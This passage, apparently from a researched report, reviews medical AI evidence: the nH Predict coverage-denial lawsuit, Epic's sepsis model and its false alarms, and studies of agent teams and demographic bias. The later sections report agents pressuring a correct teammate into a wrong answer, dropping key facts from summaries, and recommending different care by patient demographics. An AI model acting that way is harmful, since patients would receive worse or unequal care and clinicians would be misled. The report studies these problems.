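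Their findings on two other insurers suggest that the financial objective mattered more than the technology. Humana's refusals of requests for care in long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive care after a hospital stay, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it trained human reviewers on how to handle them. CVS tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should refuse.

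The court has ruled on what the plaintiffs may argue and what evidence they may see, but not on whether nH Predict caused anyone to be denied care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case will therefore depend on whether the company kept that promise, and it may never establish whether the patients needed more care.

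In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated care coordinators. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

In its latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence, called the filed rate doctrine, bars claims that challenge prices a regulator has approved (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). It responds to the plaintiffs' argument that members overpaid for their insurance. The court had set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for asking to proceed as a class action and December 2027 for being ready for trial (*Order Amending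 Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but in September it asked both sides to propose new dates.

If the allegations are true, one company caused the harm by setting its staff a target based on one model's predictions. This required no second AI system, but it did depend on staff, because the predictions could not end anyone's coverage unless people had a reason to follow them.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis can kill within hours, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice the signs. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records at many American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

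In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. A perfect model would do this every time, and random guessing would do it half the time. Epic's model did it 63% of the time, well below what the company had reported.

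At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients (843) had sepsis, and doctors had given most of these patients antibiotics in time anyway. The model identified only 183 patients whose treatment was late, or one for every 38 it flagged.

The model's target partly explains its poor results. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They disputed how Epic defined sepsis and its onset, but not Epic's calculations. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could mean that a doctor had already suspected an infection. Such a model can look accurate on past records but give doctors little new information.

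False alarms also take up the time of staff who must check them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, within weeks of admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. Even correct alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on about 227,000 hospital visits. The new version did better at every hospital system, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, however.

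The improvement didn't end the false alarms, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. If 35 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 6% of the other patients will find 21 cases and raise 58 false alarms. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, one of the four systems, had rates close to these, and about a quarter of the patients flagged there developed sepsis.

The burden is heavier if staff must respond to every high score, because the model keeps rescoring the same patients. Hospitals would then handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the new version, found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more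 accurate.

A single model produced all these errors. Several programs sending alerts to the same nurse could cause more. Suppose a nurse has time to check 20 alerts in a shift, and programs for sepsis, falls and kidney injury each send ten. The nurse could check all the alerts from any one program, but the three together leave ten unchecked, any of which could be correct. A developer testing only the sepsis program wouldn't discover this problem.

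### Warnings that helped

Neither of the two Epic validations measured deaths, but researchers have measured them for other systems. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins, at five hospitals. After adjusting for how ill patients were, they found that the death rate among flagged sepsis patients was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, so the system may not account for the whole difference. Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a system called COMPOSER. They compared earlier patients with later ones, so other changes may have contributed.

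A randomised trial gives stronger evidence, although the tool it tested was much simpler. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced electronic sepsis alerts in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia at different times, in random order. The alerts used a rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alerts.

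Even Epic's first version helped in the right setting. In a trial of about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent its alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours when staff didn't see the alerts. This is consistent with the poor results from Michigan, because a weak warning can still help if a hospital gives someone the time and the job of acting on it.

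Breast screening provides the best evidence against a general distrust of medical AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms didn't increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. The software looked for cancer itself, which doctors could later confirm, rather than a stand-in such as spending or a billing code.

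### Do teams of agents diagnose better?

Language models have made it easy to simulate a medical team. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one model plays five doctors. One keeps a list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs and a fifth checks the work. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the team had to ask for each finding and was charged a simulated fee for each test.

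In simulated tests with OpenAI's o3 model, the team diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. The same model working alone got 78.6% right at a cost of about $7,850, so the team's main advantage was its lower cost. A more expensive set-up raised the team's accuracy to 85.5%. Experienced doctors got only 20% right, but they weren't allowed to look anything up or consult colleagues. All the patients were ill, so the simulation couldn't show how often the team would order needless tests or diagnose diseases that weren't there.

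*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested teams of agents on medical questions, images and patient records. The teams didn't consistently beat a strong single model at answering written questions, and conventional specialised programs generally did better with images and records.

Choosing the best agent for each job can produce a worse team. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. They divided diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and naming the disease. Teams generally did better than single agents, but a team made up of the best performer at each step diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 77.4% for a top team whose members hadn't been selected that way.

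This loss did come from interaction, since each member did well when the researchers tested it separately. Bedi and colleagues conclude that designers need to check how well agents use one another's information. A hospital that bought the highest-scoring agent for each task from a different company could have the same problem. The agents in the study worked from real patients' old records, so they didn't affect anyone's treatment.

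### Agreement on the wrong answer

A second opinion is valuable when the two doctors make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and their unanimous agreement makes the wrong answers look more certain.

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined how six kinds of medical AI agent team reached their answers in 3,600 test cases. Teams often agreed on a wrong answer because their members shared the same gaps in knowledge. In other cases, the majority ignored an agent that had the right answer or persuaded it to change its mind, or an agent left out important information when summarising the discussion. The first failure would probably have occurred with a single model too. The other two depended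 on the team, because the correct answer or the missing fact was present before the agents combined their views.

One remedy is to appoint an agent to disagree. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added an agent that challenged the others when they settled on a diagnosis too quickly, and they report better results on medical test questions. Stronger models may also help, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test of group decisions, but that test covered subjects such as hiring, not difficult diagnoses.

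Mixing people with software may be a better way to add variety than using more agents. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models for over 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. The members answered separately, so none could persuade another to abandon a correct diagnosis.

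### Different patients, different advice

Overall accuracy can hide differences in what a model recommends for different groups of patients. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the patient's social and demographic details, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as wealthy. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

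Those were single models, so such differences can arise without a team. Discussion could correct them, as it usually did in Madigan and colleagues' tests, or make them worse, as it did in Li and colleagues'. Neither result reliably predicts how a hospital team would treat patients.

There is even less evidence on allocating beds. Shen and colleagues' simulated sepsis task comes close, because discharging a patient frees a bed. In that task, teams of agents produced cheaper policies than single agents but missed more cases. A hospital considering such a team would need to count patients sent home too early as well as beds filled, and compare the results across patient groups.

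The strongest evidence from working clinics concerns a single model. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, where some clinicians had an assistant based on GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered didn't differ significantly between the two groups.
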